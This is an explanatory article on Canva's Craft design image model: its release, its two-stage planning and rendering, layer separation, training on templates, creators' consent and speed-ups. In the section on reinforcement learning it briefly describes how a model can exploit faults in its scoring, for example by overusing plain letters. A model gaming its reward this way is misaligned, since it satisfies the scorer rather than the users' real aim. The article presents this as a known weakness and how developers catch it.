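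## 22 October 2026: what Canva released and who can use it

Canva announced Craft on 22 October 2026 in a post on its official account. According to 송, the post introduced Craft as the first frontier model made specifically for design. EconoTimes' *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (2026) reported the next day that Canva had opened the model to users worldwide and to outside developers. By contrast, Canva AI 2.0 started in April with a preview for a million people.

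Canva is aiming Craft at graphics that combine objects with text, such as posters, menus, infographics and social media posts. 송 gives the example of an advertisement, which needs the product in a particular place, a readable headline and room for a call to action such as "Book now".

### Size, shape and language

Craft's images can reach 2K resolution, which usually means about 2,000 pixels along the longer side. That is plenty for a phone screen or a slide, but print shops often ask for 300 pixels per inch. At that density, an image 2,048 pixels long would print at about 17 centimetres. Enlarged to the full height of an A4 menu, it would have about 175 pixels per inch, and on an A3 poster about 124. A poster can look fine at that density because people stand further away, but small text loses detail. On the A4 menu, a lower-case letter in a 6-point allergy notice would be only about seven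 pixels tall.

The model supports more than 30 aspect ratios (width relative to height), and Canva says users can also set custom sizes. Choosing the shape in advance matters more for designs than for most pictures. Users can usually crop the sides of a square beach photograph to make it tall, but doing the same to a square poster may cut through the headline. If they set the shape first, the model can arrange the words to fit.

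Canva also says that Craft accepts prompts in any language and can write text inside images in 55 languages. "Any language" is probably an exaggeration, since there are thousands of languages and many have little written material for a model to learn from. Writing text in an image is harder than understanding a prompt. Arabic letters, for example, change shape depending on the letters next to them, and everyday Chinese uses thousands of characters, some of which differ by a single stroke.

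The count of 55 doesn't show how accurate the text is in each language. A restaurant owner in Lisbon can spot a misspelled dish on a Portuguese menu, but would need someone who reads Thai to check a Thai version for tourists before printing it.

### Dream Lab and the API

Most people reach Craft through Dream Lab. The worldwide release evidently includes people on the free plan, but Canva does not appear to have announced how many Craft images they can make. In April, Canva planned to give free users its basic AI and a small number of credits for premium models. Free users could make far more images if Craft counts as basic AI than if each image uses a premium credit.

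Developers can use Craft through a public API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to it. For example, a cinema chain could connect its scheduling software to Craft to generate a poster for every film night, without an employee typing each prompt into Dream Lab.

Canva already had its Connect APIs and a separate Leonardo API for making images, videos and 3D models. API Evangelist's *Leonardo.AI* describes the Leonardo API as a pay-as-you-go service priced in dollars, with Leonardo's own models alongside those of other companies, including OpenAI's GPT Image. Craft would fit naturally into that catalogue, but EconoTimes refers only to "the public API", which could mean Leonardo's API or the Connect APIs.

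The difference could affect what developers can build. Canva marks some features of its APIs as previews, and its *API reference* advises developers not to use them in finished products. A preview can change without warning, and Canva will not approve an app for all its users if the app depends on one. It is unclear whether any of these restrictions applies to Craft.

Canva does not appear to have published a price per image for the API either. A price would give outsiders a rough upper limit on Craft's running cost, because Canva would be unlikely to sell images at a loss for long. They could then compare that limit with the prices of rival models.

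### What Canva promised for later

久遠 (2026) reports in *Canva、自社初の画像生成AIモデル「Craft」公開 構図を先に計画し2K出力* that Canva is developing two faster versions, Craft-fast and Craft-ultrafast. According to EconoTimes, they are meant to make generating images cheaper. Canva therefore hopes to offer cheaper versions than the one it released in October, but they are still unfinished.

Canva also plans to make Craft available to AI assistants through its MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to other software, so that developers don't have to build a separate connection between each assistant and each service. An MCP server gives the assistant a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. If a user asks for a poster, the assistant can send the image tool a prompt and a size, and the server runs the tool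 and returns the picture.

The Canva MCP server already existed, though EconoTimes describes it as "coming soon". By May 2026, Canva was inviting developers to use it to give AI assistants access to its design tools. The new part would be the connection to Craft, which would let people who prefer to work in a chatbot use Canva's image model without opening Canva. That could win back some of the work that users had been taking to ChatGPT.

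Canva also plans to add support for reference images and more advanced editing. Craft launched without reference images, although Dream Lab accepted them when it ran on Phoenix, a model two years older. For a business that wants ten illustrations in the same style, this may be a bigger problem than slightly lower image quality.

Canva also wants Craft to get better at fine print and technical drawings. A single misplaced line can make a wiring diagram wrong. Until it does, it would be safer to use Craft for the main artwork and type the small print in Canva's editor.

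EconoTimes noted on 23 October that Canva had given no release dates for the faster versions or the MCP connection. Canva does not appear to have publicly released any of the promised additions by early December.

### In what sense Craft is "first"

Different accounts of the launch call Craft the first of different things. Canva's narrowest wording is that Craft is the first image model trained from scratch by Canva Research. The earlier models show why the qualifications are needed:

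| Model | In use at Canva | Built by | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2024 | Leonardo, before the purchase | Flat images |
| Lucid Origin | By October 2025 | Leonardo's team | Flat images |
| Canva Design Model | October 2025 | Canva | Layered designs |
| Craft | October 2026 | Canva Research, with Leonardo researchers | Flat images |

The Design Model is the easiest to distinguish from Craft because it produces layered designs. Craft can therefore be Canva's first image model even though it is not Canva's first model.

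It is less clear whether Leonardo's models should count as Canva's. Canva owned both and had put its own name on Lucid Origin, so Craft is its first in-house image model only if those two are counted as Leonardo's work. There is a reasonable case for that, because Leonardo was to keep operating as its own entity after the sale, according to Capital Brief's *Leonardo.Ai begins a second life under Canva*. But some of Leonardo's researchers also worked on Craft, so calling it Canva's first reflects a change in the organisation more than a first attempt by a new group of people.

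Hale's description of Craft as Canva's first publicly available image model is harder to defend. Millions of people could use Phoenix in Dream Lab from 2024, and Leonardo sells API access to Phoenix and Lucid Origin.

Canva's post makes the boldest version of the claim, calling the model the first frontier model made specifically for design. If "first" means Canva's first, the claim depends on the word "frontier", since the Design Model was also made for design. If it means the first from any company, Canva would also have to show that no rival's model qualified, and companies such as Ideogram had been competing on accurate lettering for years. "Frontier" has no agreed threshold, so this version is mostly marketing, and the narrower claim about Canva Research is the one worth keeping.

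### Canva Shield and commercial use

Craft is covered by Canva Shield, the set of safety, privacy and legal protections that Canva introduced for its AI tools in 2023. The safety measures include automatic checks on prompts and finished pictures, much like those Canva used for Text to Image. They are particularly important for a model that makes realistic people, given the earlier criticism of Leonardo over deepfake pornography. Such checks can also block harmless requests. For example, a rule against nudity may block an image for a clinic's leaflet about breast cancer.

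The privacy settings let users decide whether Canva may train AI on their designs, and let administrators control which staff can use the AI tools. Canva Shield also includes an indemnity for eligible business customers, under which Canva promises to cover certain legal costs if someone claims that an AI-generated image infringes their rights. Free users get the filters but not the indemnity, so a sole trader on the free plan who prints a Craft image on T-shirts takes on more of the legal risk than an eligible business doing the same.

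Canva's terms for its AI products generally allow commercial use and leave ownership of the output with the user, as far as the law permits. The US Copyright Office does not consider a prompt alone enough human authorship for a picture to have copyright protection. An American café could therefore sell posters of a picture made entirely by Craft, but might be unable to stop another café from copying it. The first café's own photographs or drawings would still be protected if they appeared in the same design.

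Canva does not appear to have published a technical report or a model card for Craft. A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it tends to fail. Canva has described Craft's two stages and the kind of designs it learned from, but outside researchers would need more detail to reproduce Canva's tests or work out how much each part of the system contributes.

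## How Craft plans an image, renders it and makes it editable

### From prompt to plan

Craft uses two models in turn. The planning model works out a composition from the prompt, and the rendering model turns it into pixels. According to 송, Canva says the plan covers which elements appear, how they are arranged, their relative sizes, the visual hierarchy and the position of the text. Visual hierarchy is the order in which a viewer is likely to notice things. On a concert poster, viewers usually notice the band's name first because it is the largest element, and the ticket website's address last.

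Canva says it chose this structure to improve typography, control over the result and how closely Craft follows instructions. Craft's planning model reserves space for the headline before the rendering model draws anything, whereas a basic diffusion model may fill that space with leaves.

The planning model can also separate the words to print from the words that only describe the picture. In a request for "a cosy poster for our winter sale", "winter sale" probably belongs on the poster and "cosy" doesn't. The planning model can pass the exact wording to the rendering model, but the rendering model still has to draw the letters, so the image can contain a spelling mistake even when the plan is correct.

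Canva has described the plan only in these general terms. "Relative sizes" could mean exact measurements, or something looser such as "make the cup about twice as tall as the headline". Canva does not appear to have said which it means, how large the planning model is, or whether it is a language model. Users don't seem to be able to see the plan.

### A plan for a café poster

Canva has not published the format of Craft's plans, so real ones may look quite different from the following made-up example. Suppose a café owner asks for a poster with the headline "Slow Mornings", a cup of coffee, the price $5.50 and empty space for a logo. The canvas is 1,600 pixels wide and 2,000 tall.

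```json
{
  "canvas": {"width": 1600, "height": 2000},
  "background": "cream wall, soft light from the left",
  "elements": [
    {"name": "headline", "type": "text",
     "content": "Slow Mornings",
     "box": [150, 150, 1300, 300], "importance": 1},
    {"name": "cup", "type": "picture",
     "content": "flat white in a white cup",
     "box": [400, 600, 800, 750], "importance": 2},
    {"name": "price", "type": "text",
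     "content": "$5.50",
     "box": [600, 1430, 400, 150], "importance": 3},
    {"name": "logo space", "type": "empty",
     "box": [1150, 1700, 300, 200]}
  ]
}
```

The plan is in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a common plain-text format for structured information. Each piece of information has a label, such as "content", followed by its value. Curly brackets group the facts about one thing, and square brackets hold lists. People can read JSON without special software, and nearly every programming language can process it.

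The four numbers in each box give its left edge, top edge, width and height in pixels, with positions measured from the top left corner of the canvas. The cup starts 400 pixels from the left and 600 from the top, and is 800 wide and 750 tall. That leaves 400 pixels on its right, so it is centred horizontally.

The space for a logo shows why a plan can work better than a prompt. A basic diffusion model given the word "logo" may well draw an invented one, because its training captions mostly describe what is in the picture. The plan instead marks an area that the rendering model should fill with plain wall.

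Ordinary software can also check a plan before Canva pays for any rendering. If the planning model had put the top of the price at 1,300 instead of 1,430, the price would overlap the bottom 50 pixels of the cup's box. The software could detect this with simple arithmetic and request a new plan. Canva does not appear to have said whether Craft runs checks like this.

### How a plan can guide the rendering

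Researchers separated layout from drawing well before Craft. *Composition-Aware Graphic Layout GAN* (2022) trained a model on how designs arrange pictures and text. A year later, researchers began using large language models to plan layouts, because these models had learned a surprising amount from text alone about where things usually go.

*LayoutGPT* (Feng et al., 2023) gave a language model several captions with matching layouts, written in a format similar to the code that positions items on a web page. The language model then wrote a layout for a new caption, and the image model GLIGEN drew the picture. GLIGEN has extra trained layers that take in boxes and labels alongside the prompt. On prompts that specified the number or positions of objects, the combination did 20 to 40 percent better than systems that used the text alone.

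*LLM-grounded Diffusion* (2023), by Lian, Li, Yala and Darrell, did not need the extra training. Its language model wrote a caption and a box for each object. A control program then adjusted the cross-attention inside an ordinary diffusion model so that the word "cup", for example, mainly affected the area inside the cup's box. The program first made a rough version of each object separately, then used those versions to guide the whole picture. The method roughly doubled the base model's average accuracy on prompts that specified how many objects to show, where to place them, which object had which property, or what to leave out.

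Both teams compared their methods with image models that were bad at counting. A good 2026 model makes fewer counting mistakes, so adding a planner would probably improve it less.

Later research moved closer to Canva's kind of work. *Does Synthetic Layered Design Data Benefit Layered Design Decomposition?* (2026) describes how COLE, a 2023 graphic design system, and its open version, OpenCOLE, chain language models with diffusion models. In *ART*, Pu, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave an image model a set of boxes without specifying what belonged in each one. The model inferred the contents from the overall prompt and drew each box as a separate transparent layer. Because it processed only the area inside each box, it ran more than 12 times faster than a version that processed the full canvas for every layer, and it could handle more than 50 layers. The speedup suggests that a plan can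 save computation as well as add to it.

Canva could be passing Craft's plan to the rendering model in any of these ways, or rewriting it as a long, precise prompt. It could also skip readable plans and pass on lists of numbers from inside the planning model. A written prompt would be the easiest to build but gives the weakest control over position, because the rendering model may misinterpret a phrase like "slightly left of centre". Boxes give firmer control. Canva does not appear to have disclosed which method it uses, the size of the rendering model or whether it is a diffusion model.

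### Changing only the price

If the café raises its price from $5.50 to $6.00, only that value changes in the illustrative plan. The effect on the picture depends on how the system uses the new plan.

If the rendering model starts again from new random noise, the new poster will have the same layout, with a cup of the same size in the same place, but the cup itself will change, perhaps with a different handle or foam. Starting from the original noise should keep the cup much closer to the first version, though small differences can still appear anywhere.

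A safer method is to redraw only the price. Its box covers 60,000 of the canvas's 3.2 million pixels, or less than 2 percent. The system can copy the rest from the old poster and have the rendering model fill in the box. This is the masking described earlier, except that the user doesn't have to draw the mask because the plan already includes the price's location.

Some edits need more space than the original box. The text "$5.50 with a croissant" would not fit in 400 pixels at the same letter size, so the planning model would have to widen the box or put the text on two lines. Moving the cup would be harder because the system would have to redraw the cup's old and new areas and its shadow, which probably extends outside the box.

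According to EconoTimes, Canva claims that Craft's architecture allows more targeted changes to single elements while keeping the rest of the composition intact. This is plausible for small changes, such as editing the price, but "more targeted" is only a comparison, and Canva does not appear to have published how often the rest of the image stays the same. More advanced editing is still to come, so Magic Layers is a better option for users who need an exact change.

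### Splitting the picture with Magic Layers

Craft produces a flat image, so users have to run it through Magic Layers before they can edit details such as the price on a poster. According to EMARKETER's *Canva’s Magic Layers reframes the AI creative workflow*, the feature uses the Canva Design Model to analyse the image and separate it into text boxes, objects and a background. Magic Layers started as a public beta in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US.

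The software has to separate the cup from the wall, fill in the part of the wall that the cup hid, work out the order of the layers and convert the pictures of words into real text. PetaPixel's *Canva's New AI Tool Turns Flat Images Into Editable Layers* (2026) says that Magic Layers converts text to editable fields and preserves the original layout. Canva has not explained the steps in detail, but published research gives a good idea of how such a system can work.

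The order matters because each layer covers the ones below it. *LaDe* (2026) describes a system that both generates and separates layered designs. It includes a prompt for a model to list a design's layers from the background upwards. Text on top of a photograph must be listed after the photograph, and text must never share a layer with other elements. If the café's price shared a layer with the cup, the owner could not move one without the other.

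*LayerD* (2025) separates the pixels into layers by repeatedly removing the top layer and painting in what it hid. Removing an object cleanly involves matting, or estimating how transparent each pixel is. A pixel of steam above the coffee might be 20 percent steam and 80 percent wall. The researchers also tried LayerD on posters made by FLUX.1 [dev], an image generator from Black Forest Labs, and could then recolour, move and resize the parts. They could not score these results because a generated image has no original layers to compare with. The same problem would make it hard to measure how well Magic Layers handles Craft's images.

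Craft records the boundaries of each element as JSON, which makes the elements easier to separate. If the JSON places a cup between 400 and 1,200 pixels from the left, a program doesn't have to search the whole image for it. Research supports this approach. *Does Synthetic Layered Design Data Benefit Layered Design Decomposition?* describes CLD, a system built on ART that uses boxes to guide the separation, as an efficient alternative to heavier diffusion methods such as Qwen-Image-Layered, which it criticises for being slow.

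Canva does not appear to have published the contents of its JSON files, and it is unclear whether they come from the plan or from an analysis of the finished picture. The source matters because the rendering model may not follow the plan exactly. If it draws a cup's handle 40 pixels outside the planned box, software that uses that box to cut out the cup could lose the handle. Boundaries measured from the finished picture would include the handle but require an extra step.

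Even a clean set of layers may not be easy to edit. *ReDesign* (2026) argues that an editable file also needs the right meaning, grouping and settings for each part. The owner can move a layer that contains a picture of "$5.50" around the poster, but can't type "$6.00" into it. To make the text editable, the software has to recognise the characters and choose a matching font, size and colour. This should work fairly well for ordinary fonts. Hand-drawn lettering is much harder, and *CreatiParser* (2026) reports that artistic typography fused with its surroundings remains difficult for multi-stage systems.

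Canva's help page *Turn images into editable layers with Magic Layers*, which predates Craft, says the feature works best with graphic designs, illustrations and stylised pictures, and that photorealistic images may not separate as cleanly. The words on the café poster should therefore separate more reliably than a photorealistic cup with steam rising from it. The feature accepts single-page PNG and JPG files up to 5,000 pixels on the longer side, so Craft's 2K images are well within the limit. Each use counts towards a monthly limit on AI credits, but after the conversion the owner can change the price every week without running a model again.

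Planning separate elements, merging them into a flat picture and then using another model to separate them may seem wasteful, and some systems generate the layers directly instead. *Editing Images into Reusable Layers via Compositional Edit-Prior Distillation* (2026) lists several, including LayerDiff and PSDiffusion, and introduces LayerEditor, which edits a flat image and produces the layers of the new version in the same process. With LayerEditor, the café owner could ask for a different cup and get an editable poster back straight away.

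Canva may have had good reasons to keep the steps separate. A model that draws the whole scene at once can more easily make the light on the cup match the light on the wall. Canva also needed Magic Layers anyway, because it has to work on images from elsewhere, including photographs of old flyers. Many users only want a picture to post, so making layers for every image would waste computing power.

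### Errors, delay and things that don't fit in boxes

A mistake in the plan usually ends up in the picture. If the planning model plans four candles when the prompt asked for five, the rendering model will probably draw four. *CreatiParser* describes this problem in systems that split designs into layers, where errors in a model's initial description of the design spread to later stages. Those systems work in the opposite direction to Craft, from picture to parts, but the weakness comes from working in stages, so it probably applies to Craft too.

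A readable plan makes such errors easier to find, because software can count the candles in a JSON file much more reliably than in a picture. This helps only if a person or program checks the plan. A user who sees only the finished poster can't tell which model made the mistake, and rewriting the prompt may fix a planning error but do little about a rendering error.

Planning also takes time, because the rendering model can't start until it has at least part of the plan. Suppose a plan like the café's takes 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and the planning model writes 100 tokens a second, adding three seconds. If rendering takes six seconds, each image takes nine. Two planned images then take 18 seconds, the same as three unplanned ones, so planning saves time only if it cuts the number of attempts by more than a third. That seems achievable for a crowded menu, but the first attempt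 at a picture of a beach is often good enough without a plan. Canva is working to speed up both stages.

Some pictures are also hard to describe as a set of elements. Boxes suit a menu, where most things have their own space, but they are much less useful for two people hugging or steam curling through the letters of a headline. Too strict a plan could make such pictures stiff, while a loose one would leave most of the work to the rendering model. Canva says Craft handles people and landscapes well, so the rendering model evidently doesn't depend on neat boxes for everything, but the company hasn't shown how much the plan contributes to those pictures.

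### Rivals that plan before drawing

송 contrasts Craft with general image models that go straight from the prompt to pixels. That description fit most image generators in 2023, but several of Craft's competitors now also plan the image first.

Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, reasons about a complicated prompt before producing the final picture. It can make up to two interim images to test the composition. These could reveal problems that a list of boxes would miss, such as a pale headline that disappears against a bright sky, but making them also takes computing. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, released in September 2025, is a single model for text and images that can write out its reasoning about a prompt before drawing the picture.

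Research suggests that this kind of planning works without a separate planning model. In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to describe the intended image before generating it, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better results. The trained model scored 13 percent higher than the original on a test of prompts with several objects and properties, and 19 percent higher on a test that required general knowledge. Some of that gain came from training the drawing process at the same time, rather than from planning.

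The Chinese company Z.ai also uses two stages in GLM-Image, which it released in January 2026. A model with 9 billion parameters sets out the overall content and layout of an image, and a diffusion model with 7 billion fills in the detail. The first model passes the layout to the second as image tokens, which, unlike a JSON plan, people can't read. Unlike Canva, Z.ai published the sizes of both models and let developers download them.

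A single model loses no information between planning and drawing. In the café example, the plan includes "soft light from the left" but not how the light should fall on the foam, so a separate rendering model has to fill in that detail without guidance. A model that does both jobs can keep using all the information about the scene that it produced while planning. Separate models, however, are easier to improve one at a time. Canva could train the planning model on the layouts of its templates without retraining the rendering model.

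For a user, the more important difference may be whether the plan is available afterwards. A rival's reasoning can produce an equally good poster, as GPT Image 2's high scores for following prompts suggest, but reasoning in ordinary sentences doesn't necessarily record where the price ended up on the poster. Craft's element boundaries record that position, and Canva's existing editor can use them.

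## How Craft was trained and made faster

### What a model can learn from a template

Canva says it trained Craft on millions of human-made templates from its own library. 송 lists posters, presentations, menus, infographics and social media posts among them, so the collection contains a lot of text. In this first stage, called pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large number of examples. Later stages use far fewer examples to teach it which results people prefer.

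Templates are layered designs, so a training program can read the exact text and position of every dish and price from a bakery menu's file. With only a photograph of the menu, the program would have to estimate those details and would sometimes get them wrong.

Open Magazine, which 송 cites, adds that templates show how typography, spacing, alignment and images fit together. A model can learn from thousands of menus, for example, that prices usually line up in a column and that a dish's name is usually larger than its description.

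The template files also suit Craft's two-stage design. Canva does not appear to have explained how it turned templates into training examples, but a single template could serve both models. For the planning model, Canva could pair a short description, such as "menu for a small bakery, eight items", with the positions and sizes of the template's objects. For the rendering model, it could flatten the template into an image and pair it with the same layout. Nobody would need to draw boxes by hand, because the file already records where the designer placed everything. The caption could also include the exact text of the menu, which captions from the web rarely do.

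Training on templates can also cause problems. Many Canva templates contain filler such as "123 Anywhere St.", and a model trained on thousands of examples of it may print it on a poster when the prompt gives no address. Craft's pictures may also look like Canva templates, which probably won't bother a café but might bother a company that wants to stand out.

The claim that people made the templates is based partly on Canva's rules for contributors. According to Canva's *Updates to Our Contributor Agreement (Jan 2026)* (2026), the library does not accept AI-generated content, and Canva may review submissions with automated tools. These tools make mistakes, so the library probably contains some AI-made templates, though a small number among millions would do little harm.

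### Did Canva train Craft without photographs?

gen-ai.news' *Canva Releases AI Image Generator That Wasn’t Trained on Photographs* (2026) summarises a PetaPixel article with the same headline and says that Canva used templates instead of photographs. Canva's own wording, as 송 reports it, is weaker: the company did not train Craft mainly on photographs. A collection of 60 percent templates and 40 percent photographs would fit that description. With five million templates, it would include more than three million photographs.

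Many templates contain photographs, such as the house on a sale flyer or the food on a restaurant menu. If Canva flattens such a template for training, the photograph becomes part of the image the model learns to generate.

Craft's abilities also suggest that its training data included photographs. Canva promotes the model's people and landscapes as well as its posters, and a model can hardly learn to draw realistic skin from icons and headlines. The photographs inside Canva's templates might not have been enough. Stable Diffusion learned from more than two billion captioned images, while Canva has millions of templates, many of which repeat the same popular stock pictures. Canva therefore probably added photographs from elsewhere, perhaps from its own stock library, though it does not appear to have published a list of its sources.

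A model trained "from scratch" may still rely on photographs. Developers often take the text encoder or autoencoder from an existing system even when they train the main network themselves, and many of those components were trained on photographs. Hale's TechRadar headline, which describes Craft as "trained on human-designed templates", is safer because it doesn't rule out other training data.

gen-ai.news also argues that Canva avoids much of the copyright dispute over AI training, because it owns or licenses the content of its library. The important part of that argument is the permission. Designers can hold copyright in templates just as photographers do in photographs, so switching from one to the other would not help a company that copied them without asking. gen-ai.news compares Craft with Adobe's Firefly, which Adobe trained on licensed stock images and public domain content. Plenty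 of those were photographs, and Adobe's legal argument didn't depend on leaving them out.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pre-training, a model can produce a typical design but not reliably a good one, because its training examples ranged from excellent to mediocre. 송 reports that Canva then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and drew on feedback from professional designers.

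In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues training on a much smaller set of examples that people made or chose as correct answers. For Craft, an example might be a prompt for a jazz concert poster and a layout that a designer approved. The training program compares the model's attempt with the approved layout and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. This works well for teaching conventions, such as putting the date near the venue. But it treats one layout as the right answer, even though moving the saxophone to the other side may produce an equally good poster.

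Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring whatever the model produces. Suppose the model makes four versions of the jazz poster, which score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. In one common method, the training program subtracts the average, 0.6, from each score, giving +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. It then makes the choices behind the first poster more likely and those behind the last two less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The second poster has no effect because its score equals the average.

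Some of the scoring is easy to automate. A program can read the text in the finished picture and compare it with the prompt, for example. It can't judge nearly as well whether a poster looks good, and designers don't have time to look at every picture that a model makes during training. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. People compare pairs of pictures, and the reward model learns to give each picture a score so that the chance of someone preferring picture A to picture B is

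1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point for picture A gives about 73 percent. Once trained, the reward model can score new pictures without asking anyone.

This method has a weakness: a model can learn to exploit faults in the scoring. If the spelling checker reads large, plain letters most easily, the model may start using them everywhere, even on wedding invitations. Designers can catch this by making new comparisons, and developers usually also limit how far the model can drift from its fine-tuned version.

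It isn't clear how Canva used the designers' feedback. They may have approved layouts for fine-tuning, compared images for a reward model, or reported faults for the researchers to fix. Designers and researchers also judged more than 25,000 pairs of images, but Canva describes that work as an internal evaluation.

Canva was investing in these methods well before the launch. In April, Constellation Research reported that the company was building its own training systems, scaling up reinforcement learning and making inference faster.

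### Creators' consent and pay

Many of Canva's templates come from outside designers, whom the company calls Creators. When Canva set up its $200 million fund for them in October 2023, Perkins pledged to train AI on their work only if they opted in, according to Startup Daily. A month earlier, news had broken that a dataset reportedly used to train a Meta model contained the works of hundreds of Australian writers, including the novelist Richard Flanagan, who called it "the biggest act of copyright theft in history".

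Participating designers were to receive an initial bonus, then monthly payments for as long as Canva used their content. Adams told The Verge that the amounts would depend on factors such as how much a designer had contributed to the library and how often people had used the work. techyes' *Canva magic studio ai design new tools* (2023), which reproduces the article, notes that Canva gave no specific figures.

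That formula is easy to apply, but a design's popularity is a poor measure of what a model learns from it. Someone who designs Tamil wedding invitations might teach Craft a lot about Tamil lettering but earn far less than the designer of a popular birthday card.

Adams also said in 2023 that Canva had not trained its new Magic Studio tools on Creators' data. Canva trained Craft on the template library, so the promises about consent and pay matter much more for Craft than for those tools.

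Canva planned to pay out the $200 million fund over three years, about $67 million a year, which is less than 2 percent of its $4 billion in annual recurring revenue. The fund also covers more than AI training. In ABS-CBN's *Canva launches new AI-powered design apps, $200-M fund to pay creators*, Canva describes it as a commitment to "content and AI royalties", so part of it may be royalties Canva would have paid anyway when people used the templates. Kawalsky said in the same article that creators play a critical role in making AI possible and should be "compensated fairly". Whether they are is hard to judge, because Canva does not appear to have published the split, the number of designers it has paid or the average payment.

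The three years ended in October 2026, the month Canva released Craft, but the fund evidently still had money. Gordon reported in December that Canva would use it to pay designers when users of its new AI agent, Cora, selected the designers' templates. Someone who types a prompt into Dream Lab doesn't select a template, so the resulting picture would not trigger such a payment. Designers would benefit from the picture only through the payments for training.

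Accounts of how creators consent to training also conflict. Perkins promised an opt-in, but ABS-CBN, covering the same launch, reported that creators could opt out. Canva's January 2026 update refers to "AI/ML opt-outs", which contributors can manage in their privacy settings or through an existing form. By 2026, Canva seems to have treated templates as available for training unless the designer objected.

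This matters because most people never change a default setting. If 5 percent of 100,000 designers changed the setting, Canva would get the work of 5,000 designers under an opt-in and 95,000 under an opt-out.

Canva treated contributors who left their work published after the January update as having accepted the new agreement. That acceptance covered the whole agreement, and Canva's announcement doesn't suggest that accepting it cancelled anyone's opt-out. A late opt-out may have little effect, because once a model has learned from a template, the developer can't easily remove the template's influence without retraining the model.

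Photographs complicate consent further, because a designer may agree to let Canva train on a template that includes a picture by a photographer who has opted out. Canva does not appear to have said whether it excludes such templates from training.

### Users' own designs

Different rules apply to the designs that ordinary users make. Canva's terms of use, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, give the company a royalty-free licence to copy, store and use users' content to provide the service. Canva needs a licence like this even to show one user's design to a colleague.

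Training on users' content requires a further permission. The Phoblographer, a photography site, quotes a clause in Canva's terms that lets the company use content to develop AI products if the user opts in through the privacy settings. The clause excludes content from Canva for Education. The site's complaint was broader than the clause, claiming that the terms revealed Canva had been using people's data to train AI.

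In practice, the setting may not work like an opt-in. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Canva (Magic Studio) train on your data?*, the training options are on by default for free and Pro accounts, while Canva locks them off for Teams, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts. BAA Atlas is a minor third-party site, and its sources include Canva's AI product terms, in which Canva promises not to train on customers' material unless they opt in. However, ConductAtlas quotes a May 2026 privacy policy that lets people opt out in certain circumstances, which fits better with a setting that starts switched on. Free users can check the setting themselves.

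The terms for unfinished AI features are broader. People who try these features give Canva a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use their prompts and results for purposes that include training its models. If Canva tests the faster versions of Craft under those terms, testers will not be able to withdraw that permission.

Canva says the templates used to train Craft came from its content library, which is separate from the work people keep in their accounts. There is no good evidence that Canva trained Craft on users' private designs.

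Some organisations need more certainty than that. Open.Ed, the University of Edinburgh's open education service, helps staff make teaching materials that anyone can reuse. It will use AI-generated content only if the creators of the model's training data consented to its use. Open.Ed's *Creating OERs & Canva Gen AI Features* concludes that the legal status of Canva's AI images is uncertain, partly because Canva also uses open-source models from its partners. Canva could answer this objection more easily for Craft because it trained the model itself, but it would have to account for all the training data, including any photographs.

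### Fewer steps through distillation

Canva says Craft is about ten times faster than its first internal version, and credits distillation and a custom inference engine for planning.

Distillation trains a fast model, the student, to reproduce the results of a slower one, the teacher. If Craft's rendering model is a diffusion model, the obvious use is to reduce the number of denoising steps.

Running the original model for four steps instead of fifty doesn't give the same result. At the start, the random noise could still become many different pictures. A cat, for example, could face left or right, so the network's best prediction is roughly an average of the two, which is a blur. Small steps do little harm, because the image soon starts to resemble one of these pictures and the next prediction is sharper. One large step would take the image most of the way to the blur.

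The student has a clearer target because the teacher's small steps lead from a given starting noise to one particular cat, perhaps facing left. The student learns to get from that noise to that cat in fewer steps. In one version of the method, it learns to do in one step what the teacher does in two, then becomes the teacher for the next student. Four rounds of this reduce 64 steps to 4.

Distillation can also halve the work within each step. The guidance formula described earlier needs two predictions, one with the caption and one without. A student model can learn to produce the combined result in a single prediction.

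The student usually loses some detail or variety. Small text is especially vulnerable, because a slight blur can close the gap in a letter "e" and make it look like an "o". A design company therefore can't cut steps as freely as a company whose users mostly want landscapes. Distillation also adds to the one-off cost of training.

A student can also be a smaller network than its teacher, which makes each step faster without changing the number of steps. Canva does not appear to have said which kind of distillation it used or how many steps Craft takes.

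### Faster planning

When rendering gets faster, planning takes up a larger share of the wait. Suppose planning takes 2 seconds and each rendering step takes 0.2 seconds. These times are illustrative, not Canva's measurements.

| Version | Planning | Rendering | Total | Planning's share | Speed compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rendering steps | 2 s | 10 s | 12 s | 17% | 1× |
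| 4 rendering steps | 2 s | 0.8 s | 2.8 s | 71% | 4.3× |
| 4 rendering steps and faster planning | 0.4 s | 0.8 s | 1.2 s | 33% | 10× |

After distillation, planning takes 71 percent of the time, so it is the next thing to speed up. Even instant rendering would only cut the total to 2 seconds, six times faster than the first version. To become ten times faster than the first version, the distilled system in this example would have to plan five times faster. Craft's real times may be quite different, but the same arithmetic could explain why Canva built an engine specifically for planning.

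An inference engine is the software that runs a trained model on chips. If Craft's planning model writes a plan one token at a time, as a language model does, the chip normally has to read the whole model from memory for every token. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3,200 gigabytes a second can read that model 200 times a second, so a 300-token plan would take at least 1.5 seconds, however fast the chip can calculate.

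Storing each parameter in one byte can shorten this by halving the amount of reading, at some risk to accuracy. Another way is to have a much smaller model predict the next few tokens and the planning model check them all in a single read. This method suits plans in a format like JSON because much of the text is predictable. In the café plan, the label "box" is always followed by a bracket and four numbers. The engine could also insert the fixed labels, so the model would generate only the words and numbers. Canva does not appear to have described how its engine works.

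The tenfold figure is hard to compare with anything outside Canva. The first internal version of a model is often slow because researchers check that it works before they spend time making it fast. A time in seconds would let users compare Craft with its rivals, but Canva does not appear to have published one.

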